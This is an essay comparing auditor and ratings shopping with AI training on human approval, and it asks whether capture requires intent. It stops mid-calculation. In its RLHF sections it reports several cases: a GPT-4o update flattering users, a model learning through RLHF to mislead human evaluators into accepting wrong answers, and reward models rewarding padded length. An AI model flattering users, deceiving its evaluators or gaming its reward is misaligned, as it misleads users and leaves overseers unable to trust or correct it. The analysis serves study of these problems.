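# Whether Capturing an Overseer Requires Intent: Auditor Shopping and AI Trained on Human Approval

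## How audits and human feedback are supposed to correct

Auditors check companies' accounts, rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay, and human raters judge the quality of an AI system's answers. Each is an overseer, meaning a person or body whose judgment should correct another party. An overseer is captured when its judgments consistently favour the party it oversees over the purpose of the oversight. Capture might happen without the bribes, threats or flattery that people usually picture, if lenient overseers keep their posts and strict ones lose them.

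Alder and Birch are two invented companies in financial trouble, with accounts that make them look healthier than they are. Alder bribes its auditor, who approves the accounts. Birch hires an auditor who objects to its accounts, replaces that firm with another, which also objects, and then hires Carver & Co., which approves them. Birch stays with Carver for years. Carver is lenient, meaning that it tends to approve accounts that a more accurate judgment would reject. Nobody at the firm has taken a bribe or knowingly bent a rule, and it would have approved the same accounts for any client.

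Alder has real counterparts. The Los Angeles Times, in *Accountant Pleads Guilty in ESM Case*, reported that Jose Gomez admitted knowingly certifying false accounts for ESM Government Securities, a Florida dealer whose collapse in 1985 set off a banking crisis in Ohio. His case is less clear-cut than the invented one. Gomez's lawyer said that his client took no kickbacks, only loans from ESM officials, some of which he never repaid, and that he learned of the losses after two years and then kept quiet. Some real companies also change auditors more often than Birch, though this is unusual. Bloomberg Law, in *Auditor-Hopping Is Rare, but 13 Small Companies Defy the Trend* (2024), identified thirteen public companies that had each hired and fired auditors more than seven times in a decade. All had shares trading below a dollar. The number of changes alone doesn't show whether any of them wanted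 a more lenient auditor.

Judged by the state they are in, Alder's auditor and Carver are both captured, because an investor who relies on either one gets the same misleading approval. Someone who thinks of capture as a kind of wrongdoing would say that only Alder's auditor is captured, and scholars dispute whether intent belongs in the definition. Knowing what an auditor does and who chooses one helps answer this question.

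### The company audit

Investors and lenders have to rely on accounts that a company's own managers prepare. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines those accounts and publishes an opinion on them. In the United States, a group of the company's directors called the audit committee is directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* bars stock exchanges from listing a company that breaks this requirement. The arrangement takes the choice away from the managers whose work the auditor will examine, but the company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

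A company hopes for a clean opinion, formally called "unqualified", in which the auditor states that the accounts are presented fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. That wording comes from *AS 3101*, a standard issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of US public companies. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers the other results. In a qualified opinion, the auditor finds the accounts fair except for a particular matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor finds that they are not fair, and in a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion. Researchers often use "modified opinion" for everything that isn't clean, including another kind of warning, the going-concern opinion.

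A going-concern opinion addresses whether a company can stay in business. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2415*, the auditor must decide whether there is substantial doubt that the company can do so for a reasonable period, up to a year past the date of the accounts. The auditor starts from warning signs such as repeated losses, a loan default or the loss of a main customer. If these raise substantial doubt, the auditor considers what the managers plan to do about it (sell assets, borrow, cut spending) and how likely the plans are to work. If substantial doubt remains, the auditor adds a paragraph to the report directly after the opinion, even if the accounts themselves are in order.

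Auditors have a lot of room for judgment, but they must decide yes or no whether there is substantial doubt about a company's survival. The PCAOB forbids conditional wording, so an auditor can't write that there may be substantial doubt if the losses continue. Two honest auditors with the same evidence can therefore reach opposite conclusions, because one needs stronger plans from the managers to be convinced. Such leniency is also hard to prove from a single case. Under the same PCAOB standard, a company's collapse within a year of a report with no warning is not in itself evidence of a poor audit, since auditors are not responsible for predicting the future.

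Managers have good reason to want to avoid a going-concern opinion, which typically brings a fall in the share price, a credit downgrade and trouble raising new money, according to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019). This gives them a motive for opinion shopping, which means choosing or keeping an auditor in the expectation of a more favourable opinion. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* quotes the SEC's somewhat narrower definition, "the search for an auditor willing to support a proposed accounting treatment" that serves the company's reporting aims, even though it might make the reporting less reliable. "Search" suggests changing auditors, but a company can also shop by keeping its present auditor if that auditor is the most lenient available.

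Most changes of auditor need no such explanation. According to PCAOB staff in *Data Points* (2025), about 11% of US companies changed auditor in an average year between 2005 and 2024. When the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed companies that had switched, an estimated 36% gave lower fees as one of their reasons. About 22% said the auditor had resigned or declined to stand again, so the choice isn't always the company's. The survey is old and has wide margins of error. European Union law also forces some changes. *Audit Rotation 2022*, by the accountants' federation Accountancy Europe, explains that companies such as listed firms and banks must normally replace their auditor after ten years at most, because long familiarity might weaken the auditor's independence.

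US rules make a change of auditor visible. According to Debevoise, the company must report the departure within four business days, disclose any serious disagreement over accounting or the scope of the audit, and file a letter in which the former auditor agrees or disagrees with the company's version of events. An attentive investor could use these filings to follow Birch from one auditor to the next, but they wouldn't stop Birch from switching.

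### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

AI developers face a version of the investor's problem because they need to know whether a model's answers are good but have no formula for it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert describes people's preferences as the proxy that developers use instead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to train a model on those preferences.

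The model in training goes by the name of the policy. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and it responds by drawing one of them. Before RLHF begins the policy has already learned to produce fluent text from a vast amount of writing, and usually to follow instructions from a smaller set of worked examples. RLHF then goes like this:

1. The policy produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Raters do this many thousands of times.
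2. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answer a rater would prefer. It can then give a score to any answer, including answers that no person has seen.
3. The policy answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and gradient descent adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

Gradient descent improves a model in small steps. At each step, a computer works out which slight change to each of the model's internal numbers would bring the result closer to the goal, then makes those changes.

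Early RLHF used few prompts by present standards. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Lambert gives 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. They can also repeat the process with fresh comparisons of the new policy's answers. By 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training, and developers use RLHF alongside methods in which a program checks the answer, as it can for a sum or a piece of code. Human approval matters most for answers that a program can't check.

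Paying people to score every answer in step 3 would cost far too much, so a reward model scores them instead. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes even the comparisons in step 1 as a "critical bottleneck". The policy trains against a model of what raters like, and what raters like is itself a proxy for what is good.

### Goodhart's law and the hopeful reply

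Both arrangements turn a measure of quality into a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF also gives the popular version of Goodhart's law, which it credits to Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A clean audit opinion is less informative once companies can get one by choosing the right auditor rather than by being sound.

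In RLHF, Goodhart's law follows a recognisable pattern. At first, the reward model's scores and the real quality of the answers rise together. Then the scores keep rising while quality levels off and falls, because the policy has started producing answers that the reward model scores wrongly. The drift penalty is meant to prevent this. Length is a common example. Average users tend to prefer longer answers, which look more thorough, so the policy produces longer answers whether or not the extra words help anyone.

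A hopeful reply is that people can correct a flawed measure. If the reward model overvalues length, raters will notice the padding and mark it down, and the developers will retrain the reward model on the new comparisons. If auditors are missing something, a regulator can tighten the standard. On this view, Goodhart's law describes a nuisance that people can manage by correcting the measure regularly, and a good deal of experience supports this.

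In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model praised them. This was extreme sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false or unsound. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later, so people did correct the problem quickly, but only after release. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's own account, the training signal came partly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the benchmarks looked good, and users preferred the new version in comparison tests. Some expert testers said the model "felt off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and released it anyway.

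Audits and human feedback can correct a model only if someone's judgment stays accurate while everything else is under pressure, because people can reject a bad answer only if they recognise it as bad. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they still do after the model is trained. The model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and human evaluators had three minutes to judge each one. In the version where the reward model had learned from judgments on this same task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after it, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times. Training had made the wrong answers harder to detect without making the model's answers more correct.

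Three minutes is a short time, and the model was tiny by 2026 standards, so those percentages should not be applied to current systems. The experiment is relevant to Birch because the evaluators became less accurate even though nobody had bribed them or built deception into the training. They earned $3 for a right judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave them good reason to be accurate, and the researchers used ordinary training methods.

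Rules on auditor independence fit fairly well with the tempting idea that overseers are safe as long as nobody is trying to corrupt them. On this view, honest people's errors should roughly cancel over many judgments, since some will be too strict and others too lenient, and it would take a briber to make them all lean the same way. As Debevoise summarises them, the rules cover ties between the auditor and the client: a job, a financial stake, a business relationship or a conflict of interest. Alder's auditor would fail at once, while Carver, as far as we know, would pass on every count.

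But errors cancel only if all of them are included in the average. Birch met three auditors, and two of them were strict. An average of the three opinions would have served Birch's investors quite well, but they got only Carver's opinion each year because Carver was the firm that stayed.

The question about capture and intent therefore has two parts. The first is whether a process that keeps some overseers and replaces others can produce capture when neither the auditor nor the company intends it. Birch's directors may have looked for a lenient auditor. They may equally have dropped the two strict firms because their audits were slow, expensive and unpleasant, as strict audits tend to be, without thinking about leniency at all. The second is whether training an AI model on human approval is a case of the same process. The two cases differ in that Birch replaced its auditors, whereas in RLHF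 the same raters can stay throughout while training changes which answers they see.

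## Whether intent belongs in the definition of capture

If Birch's directors were only avoiding unpleasant audits, they haven't captured anyone under the definition that two Harvard scholars of regulation, Carpenter and Moss (2014), give in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Carpenter and Moss were writing about government agencies rather than auditors. They consider regulation captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An industry that merely benefits from its regulator hasn't captured it. Some part of the industry must "actively and knowingly push regulation away from the public interest".

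### The case for requiring intent

A researcher who claims capture must then establish a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the regulation should achieve that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. The researcher must also show that policy moved away from that goal and towards the industry, and give evidence that the industry intended this shift and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

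Carpenter and Moss insist on evidence of intent because an industry can gain from its regulator in innocent ways. The agency may make mistakes or drift over the years from what legislators asked of it. The gain may be a coincidence or a by-product of rules that serve the public.

They object most to the habit of inferring intent from effects, which they trace to the economist George Stigler, who held that industries acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. In a 1975 note, which they quote, Stigler told researchers to work out who gained and who lost from a policy, and wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". On this reasoning, if licensed plumbers earn more once the law shuts out unlicensed ones, then the law was meant to raise their earnings, and nobody needs to find a letter or a meeting that shows this intent.

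Stigler's method is unreliable because it can hardly fail to find winners. Another economist, Roger Noll, pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others. Direct evidence of intent can also be weak. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would come to see things as the railroads did. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as a sign that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one interested observer predicted this. Olney also expected the commission's views to change gradually, which does little to suggest bribery.

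They accept that such a demanding test may miss real cases because they think unfounded claims of capture are far more common. The American case they consider closest to meeting all three standards is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the airline business, and even there they describe proof of the industry's role as elusive. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach calls the definition "exceptionally demanding", though he attributes this mainly to the difficulty of defining the public interest.

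The rest of the definition already excludes many of the cases that an intent requirement is meant to exclude. If an industry benefits only as a by-product of rules that serve the public, that isn't capture, because policy hasn't moved away from the public interest. Coincidences and isolated mistakes are excluded because they don't consistently favour the industry. The remaining cases are drift and persistent mistakes. If an agency drifts towards an industry for twenty years, the public is as badly protected as it would be if the industry had planned it.

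Carpenter and Moss measure the severity of capture by its effects. Capture is strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or wholly replaced, and weak when the regulation still does more good than harm. They add in a footnote that regulation made entirely to serve an industry could still count as weakly captured, because the degree of capture depends on how much the public interest suffers. It would be consistent to define capture itself by its effects too, and to treat intent as one possible cause.

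### Influence without corruption

In the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American bank regulators repeatedly sided with banks. In 1992, for example, a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over her credit card's late fees. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. As a result, Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business because the rules suited it. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Smiley lost.

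The law professor James Kwak tells this story in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter of the same book, and doubts that it meets the editors' definition. The regulators could honestly have believed that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper. The crisis doesn't prove them wrong, because a reasonable gamble can turn out badly. So he looks for reasons honest officials might lean towards the industry, and calls the result "cultural capture".

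Kwak proposes that regulators are more likely to agree with people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know. His evidence comes mostly from experiments. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another study, researchers gave some players a star, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and other players then offered more money to those with stars. Kwak also describes a visit to a large financial company in 2010 by officials who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive mistook a man who worked for the company's regulator for one of the visiting officials, and the man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

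These experiments didn't involve bank regulators, and Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a blog post about the chapter, Kwak (2013) wrote that the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". A regulator who favours banks because bankers impress her may sign the same orders as one who favours them because she has read a lot of free-market economics.

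Kwak says that cultural capture can lead to the same outcome as the traditional kind but is "not necessarily capture as strictly defined" in the book. The editors reply that they would apply their usual test, which is whether the firms deliberately set out to shape the regulator's thinking for private gain. They don't require the regulator to know what is happening. Kwak and the editors therefore agree that an honest overseer can be captured, but differ over whether the industry must have intended it. In practice they may not differ often, since Kwak expects sophisticated firms to cultivate their regulators on purpose whenever they can.

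Political theorists have a related idea, institutional corruption. Dennis Thompson, in *Ethics in Congress* (1995), applied it to politicians who receive something useful in their job, such as a campaign contribution, and do the donor a service under conditions that tend to damage the democratic process. For Thompson, that tendency makes the exchange corrupt, whatever the politician's motive. In *Republic, Lost* (2011), Lawrence Lessig emphasized dependence. Members of Congress should depend on voters, but they also depend on campaign donors, and this second dependence can pull the institution away from its purpose even if every member is honest.

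Auditors depend on their clients' fees, and so did at least one bank regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded partly by fees from the institutions it supervised, and Kwak writes that it seemed to court these "customers" with the promise of lax regulation. It could do so because banks had some choice of regulator. Carpenter and Moss mention banks that chose their legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator, which is similar to a company shopping for an auditor.

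Still, neither cultural capture nor dependence quite describes Carver. Both explain why an overseer would favor the party it oversees, but Carver has no such bias, since it would approve the same accounts for a stranger who paid nothing.

### Whose intent, and intent to do what

People who argue about whether there was intent often have different parties in mind. Carpenter and Moss look for intent in the overseen party. Someone who assumes a captured auditor is corrupt looks for it in the overseer. Stigler looked for the purpose of legislation, which places the intent with whoever designed the arrangement, perhaps at the industry's request.

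Rietberg (1988), in *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*, argued that the underlying causes of opinion shopping are systemic, and proposed a set of inquiry centres under the SEC to make audits more independent. If he was right, replacing dishonest managers with honest ones would not be enough. Even so, the legislators who let companies choose their own auditors may not have wanted lenient audits. The designer of a system can make it favour leniency through carelessness, or while pursuing another goal such as lower cost. In RLHF the designer is the developer, who usually wants good answers but gets answers that people approve of. Whether the model itself can intend anything is a separate question.

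The person's intent also matters. Nearly everyone who faces a judge wants a favourable verdict, and wanting one is not corrupt. A company that wants a clean opinion can get one by correcting its accounts. It can also look for an auditor who shares its reading of a disputed accounting rule because it sincerely believes the present auditor has misread it. Or it can look for an auditor who will approve accounts it knows to be wrong. The company wants the auditor to judge badly only in this last case.

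An outsider will struggle to tell these companies apart. Wallach makes a similar complaint about a study in the book that inferred capture from business groups' steady success in influencing rules at the US Department of Transportation. He says the same data would result from "business winning arguments legitimately".

The SEC's definition of opinion shopping, from a rule in the Federal Register (1988), includes the company's purpose, because the accounting treatment it has in mind must be "designed to help a company achieve its reporting objectives". The company needn't intend to mislead anyone. It is enough that the treatment "might frustrate reliable reporting".

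The auditor needs only to be "willing", and an auditor can be willing out of greed, fear or honest conviction. The SEC goes on to say that such willingness suggests a possible lack of scepticism and independence. This is a tentative judgment about the auditor's attitude, not about what the auditor wanted. Carver could therefore be the auditor in a case of opinion shopping even if its only purpose was to do its job as it understood it.

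### Four cases

Two of the cases in the table are versions of Alder and Birch. In another, a regulator assigns auditors by lottery and a company happens to draw a lenient one. The last involves a real firm, BF Borgers, that fabricated audit work. The right-hand column shows whether investors lose the protection an audit should give them, regardless of what anyone intended.

| Case | Capture as Carpenter and Moss define it | Opinion shopping as the SEC defines it | Investors lose the check |
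|---|---|---|---|
| A company bribes its auditor every year | Yes | Only if it searched for an auditor it could bribe | Yes |
| A company leaves strict auditors out of annoyance and ends up with a lenient one | No | No | Yes |
| A lottery gives a company a lenient auditor | No | No | Yes, until the next draw |
| An auditor invents audit work and the client doesn't know | No | No | Yes |

Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025) lists a bribe offered to get an auditor to look the other way among the allegations in a lawsuit and a congressional report. This looks like an easy case of capture, but only because the bribe worked. An auditor who turns down such an offer and reports it is not captured, however corrupt the client.

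An accepted bribe may change less than it appears to. Christopher Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. According to Wallach's summary, Carrigan found documented bribery and excessive gifts there, but also broad public support for favouring energy production, the policy that critics attributed to capture. Corrupt intent is therefore not sufficient for capture, and the remaining cases bear on whether it is necessary.

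In the annoyance case, the directors act from an ordinary motive and don't knowingly push the audit away from its purpose. Kwak quotes Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's suggestion that regulators go along with firms because they want "a conflict-free work life", and a finance director may want the same.

The directors might have no idea that the two firms were strict, might half suspect it and prefer not to ask, or might know that the audits were unpleasant because the auditors kept finding problems. Somewhere along this range, their conduct becomes intentional enough to count as capture for Carpenter and Moss. But an investor who reads Carver's opinion is equally misled in every case. If "capture" is meant to describe what has happened to the oversight, it would be odd for the answer to depend on what the directors suspected.

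The lottery is a harder test for a definition without intent. It seems a stretch to say that a company has captured an auditor it picked at random, and many people would just call this a bad auditor. But while the auditor stays, its judgments consistently favour the company, so the company's investors are in the same position as Birch's.

Birch and the lucky company differ in what keeps a lenient auditor in place. The next draw may well give the lucky company a strict auditor, and other companies will already have drawn strict ones, so the errors don't all lean the same way. Birch would find a strict auditor unpleasant and replace it again. But if the lottery's rules let the lucky company keep its auditor, and it does so because the auditor is lenient, then it is auditor shopping too.

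In the BF Borgers case, the intent was the auditor's. In May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged the firm and its owner with a fraud that affected more than 1,500 filings. According to the SEC, staff copied the papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new work. The papers recorded planning meetings and reviews that never happened. The firm had told its clients that its work would meet the PCAOB's standards, but at least three-quarters of those filings relied on work that didn't. The firm and its owner settled without admitting or denying the findings.

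A client who believed these assurances did nothing to bring about a lenient audit. Other clients may have been less innocent. Going Concern's *PSA to Clients*, a post on an accounting trade blog, says that the firm was known for shoddy audits long before the charges and raises the possibility, without offering evidence, that this reputation attracted some clients.

The firm presumably wanted to be paid for work it hadn't done, which is different from wanting to help its clients. Investors lost the check either way, because an auditor who doesn't examine the accounts can't correct them. Investors may also have received misleading accounts, but the SEC's findings concern the missing work and don't establish how many of the accounts were wrong. A client with false accounts gained an approval at its investors' expense, while one with sound accounts paid for an audit it didn't receive.

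### Blame, proof and the loss of correction

When the SEC dealt with BF Borgers, it treated blame separately from the loss of a working audit. It fined the firm $12 million and its owner $2 million, and permanently suspended both from practising before it. According to the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024), the auditor's conduct had also "caused audit clients to violate" their own reporting duties. The clients had to hire a new auditor and consider whether to correct earlier filings. Even a client that had known nothing of the misconduct couldn't use the firm's audit reports in its next annual report, because investors needed a real audit whether or not the client was to blame.

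The best reason for keeping intent in the definition also concerns blame, because most people hear "captured" as an accusation. Wallach thinks the word has done so well in politics because it lets people accuse officials of bad faith while sounding like neutral scientists. Anyone who calls Carver captured should therefore make clear that they are describing its judgments and not questioning its honesty. Using the word with this caveat seems better than having no word for Birch's situation, which is just as harmful to investors as Alder's and probably harder to notice.

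Carpenter and Moss need evidence of intent to prove capture because they usually can't observe whether a regulator has been too lenient. Nobody can rerun the 1990s with stricter banking rules and compare the results. An audit is easier to check. If independent auditors re-examined a sample of the accounts that Carver had approved, and rejected many of them, they would have good evidence of leniency even without emails showing intent. Re-examining the accounts can therefore partly replace evidence of intent, which is valuable where the quality of a judgment is hard to measure.

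The SEC's 1988 rules, as published in the Federal Register, avoid the need to prove intent in another way, by requiring disclosures regardless of why a company changed auditors. The company must disclose disagreements with the old auditor and certain unresolved warnings from it, such as that it could no longer rely on what managers said, even if the managers never replied. If the company consulted the new auditor about one of these matters in roughly the two years before hiring it, the company must also describe the issue and the new auditor's view.

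The SEC had also proposed requiring companies to name any other accountants they had consulted on the same issues and to report any of their views that differed from the new auditor's. It dropped the idea, citing its "questionable relevance" to opinion shopping. So a company that asked five outside firms about a disputed question and hired the only one that agreed with it did not have to tell investors about the other four.

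## How selection alone produces lenient oversight

Selection can make oversight lenient by picking out either a lenient auditor or an ordinary auditor's mistake in the company's favour. When a company hires the only firm out of five that agrees with it, it may have found either one. Investors get the same misleading opinion this year in both cases, but a lenient firm will probably approve next year's accounts too, while an ordinary one may well object.

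### The best of several honest verdicts

Luck alone can produce a large bias. Suppose several raters estimate the value of the same bond. Each is right on average, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with standard deviation σ, a measure of the errors' typical size. Published ratings will be right on average if the seller publishes one at random, but too high on average if the seller gets two and publishes the higher.

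The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of two honest ratings has no bias, so the bias in the higher rating is half the expected gap. For independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 2σ/√π, so the bias is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. The bias grows with the number of ratings, though each extra one adds less.

| Ratings the seller obtains | Average excess of the best one over the truth | Chance that the best one is too high |
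|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 87.5% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 96.9% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 99.9% |

If five honest raters estimate the value of a bond worth $100, and their errors have a standard deviation of $10, a seller who publishes only the highest estimate will publish a value of almost $112 on average.

Audit opinions are closer to a yes or no, but the same thing happens. If each auditor has an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a company's accounts, the company has a 49% chance of finding one who approves if it can try three, and an 89% chance if it can try ten. Judging by a single year, Carver might have been no more lenient than the two firms Birch dropped.

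The calculation depends on the errors being independent. If raters use the same data and methods, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and a seller will have less variation in ratings to exploit. With a correlation of 0.5 between two raters' errors, the bias from picking the higher rating falls from 0.56σ to 0.40σ. The drawback is that all the ratings can then be wrong together.

In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) used this kind of selection to explain why so many mortgage-related securities had inflated credit ratings before the financial crisis. In their model, rating agencies always report honestly. An issuer (the institution selling a security) can ask one or two agencies for a private "shadow rating" and then decides which ratings to pay to publish. Investors bid for the security in an auction.

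When an issuer has two ratings for a security, publishing both leaves investors less uncertain, and they will pay more for that because they dislike risk. But the lower rating also reduces their estimate of what the security is worth. Hiding the lower rating gains the issuer very little if the two are close, but it can be profitable if they are far apart. Skreta and Veldkamp define a complex asset as one with noisier ratings, and they describe a threshold of complexity above which shopping becomes worthwhile.

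The full model has more than one threshold. The issuer of a very simple asset also publishes only one rating, because publishing costs money and a second rating would just repeat the first. This does investors no harm. Ratings of extremely complex assets are so noisy that investors largely ignore them and issuers stop buying them. In the paper's numerical example, the bias grows with complexity and disappears only when the noise in the ratings is nearly three times investors' initial uncertainty about the asset.

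Issuers began paying for ratings in the early 1970s, but concern about inflated ratings came only decades later, possibly because assets had become more complex. Sales of one complex type, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), rose from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. Mark Adelson, a research director at the investment bank Nomura, told Congress that with such products "reasonable professionals starting with the same facts can reasonably reach different conclusions". In the model, issuers also have a motive to make their assets more complex, because the highest rating tends to be higher when ratings vary more.

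Complex CDOs defaulted more often than ordinary corporate bonds with the same rating, which fits this account. It also fits a simpler one, in which many agencies made the same honest mistake, such as underestimating how many mortgages would default together. Skreta and Veldkamp mention this possibility in a shorter essay, *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* (2009). They also accept that the agencies may have been unlucky, and that it would take many more years of data to tell.

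### Why investors have to be unaware

The model works only if investors take each published rating at face value. If they knew that issuers hide bad ratings, they would treat a missing rating as bad news. An issuer whose second rating was only slightly lower would then publish it so that investors didn't assume something worse. The remaining silent issuers would look even worse, so more of them would publish, until hiding a rating no longer helped. Economists call this unravelling. Skreta and Veldkamp defend their assumption by pointing out that investors' experience came mostly from simple assets, and that even a rational investor would need to see many complex ones fail before suspecting a bias.

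Investors could also correct the bias if they knew how many ratings the issuer had obtained. If a published rating was the best of five, they could subtract 1.16σ, and the typical error of the result would be about 0.67σ, smaller than that of a single honest rating. So concealing the number of ratings does much more damage than choosing the best one. Investors would have learned something close to that number under the disclosure rule that the SEC proposed and then dropped in 1988.

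This is why more competition, the usual remedy for a badly run market, doesn't help here. Skreta and Veldkamp show that adding agencies either leaves the bias unchanged or makes it worse, since issuers have more ratings to choose from. Competition may also make shadow ratings cheaper, which would encourage issuers to collect more of them.

Issuers could get around a rule forcing them to publish every rating, though in theory it would solve the problem. An agency can give informal advice that stops just short of a rating, and an issuer can alter the security slightly so that an unwelcome rating no longer applies. Repealing the rules that make many banks and pension funds hold only highly rated assets would reduce the reward for shopping without ending it.

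Another option is to have investors pay for ratings. An investor who has bought several has no reason to ignore the bad ones when bidding. But investors can avoid paying by watching prices, which partly reflect what better-informed buyers know. And if buyers share the cost of producing a rating, a lone buyer would have to pay all of it, so there may be no buyers at all. Skreta and Veldkamp think large institutions might buy ratings anyway, and note that even biased ratings may be better than none.

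A single regulated agency that rated every bond would end shopping, although it would have little incentive to be accurate. According to the shorter essay, investors may have learned from the crisis to discount ratings, but the next new kind of asset could start the problem again.

No agency in this model is captured, because each one's published and unpublished ratings, taken together, are right on average. Only the published ratings consistently favour issuers. Carver is different because its opinions as a whole show the same leniency.

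### Keeping the lenient judge

If some auditors are consistently more lenient than others, clients can produce a lenient market without ever comparing verdicts. In an invented example, a thousand companies are divided equally between lenient and strict auditors. Each year, 5% of the lenient auditors' clients and 15% of the strict auditors' clients leave. Those who leave choose a new auditor at random, with an equal chance of getting either type.

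In the first year, 25 companies leave lenient auditors and 75 leave strict ones. Half of these 100 companies end up with a lenient auditor and half with a strict one. The lenient auditors lose 25 clients and gain 50, so they now have 525, or 52.5% of the market. No auditor has changed its standards, and no company has looked for a lenient one.

If L is the lenient share this year, next year's share is:

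L − 0.05L + ½[0.05L + 0.15(1 − L)] = 0.9L + 0.075

The lenient share stops changing when L = 0.9L + 0.075, which gives L = 0.75. Each year closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the share is about 66% after ten years. At 75%, the same number of companies leave each type of auditor every year, because strict auditors lose three times as large a fraction of their clients but have only a third as many.

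Only the ratio of the two leaving rates affects where the market settles. If both rates doubled, the lenient share would still settle at 75%, but sooner. The assumption that companies choose blindly matters more. Suppose companies instead choose auditors in proportion to how many clients each auditor has, perhaps because they ask other companies for a recommendation. The first year looks the same, but the lenient share then passes 75% in about eleven years and keeps rising towards 100%. Strict auditors survive in the original version only because half of the companies that leave an auditor choose a strict one, no matter how few clients strict auditors have left.

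Data on auditor changes would be needed to show whether real companies leave strict auditors faster. But something similar has happened in medicine, where researchers who test a drug act as overseers of its maker. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how cardiologists came to accept drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats as a way to prevent heart attacks. The field was divided around 1980. Bernard Lown of Harvard warned that the drugs could make some patients worse, and his colleagues judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped, which takes weeks rather than years to establish.

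Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. The funding helped those researchers publish a great deal, and they went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. When Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry. In 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs caused at least tens of thousands of deaths.

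The companies had a purpose, even if the researchers were sincere. Carpenter and Moss could therefore call this capture if the companies knew they were pushing the research away from patients' interests. Holman and Bruner argue that the companies didn't need to corrupt anyone.

### Separating selection from a change of standards

When average leniency rises, either lenient overseers have gained ground or individual overseers have become more lenient, or both. An equation by George Price, an American who worked on evolutionary theory in London, separates the two exactly. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that it applies to any population whose members have a measurable trait, whether or not they are alive. It reads:

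Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

For auditors, z is an auditor's leniency, and Δz̄ is the change in average leniency from one year to the next, with each auditor weighted by its number of clients. An auditor's growth, w, is its number of clients next year divided by its number this year, and w̄ is the average growth. Dividing by w̄ removes the effect of any change in the size of the whole market.

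The first part of the sum is the selection term, where Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and leniency. This covariance is positive when more lenient auditors tend to grow faster. The second part is the within-overseer term, where Δz is the change in an individual auditor's leniency and E is the weighted average.

In the illustration, z is 1 for a lenient auditor and 0 for a strict one, so average leniency is just the lenient share. During the first year the lenient auditors go from 500 clients to 525, a growth of 1.05, while the strict ones go from 500 to 475, a growth of 0.95. Average growth is 1. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z:

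(0.5 × 1.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0) − (1 × 0.5) = 0.025

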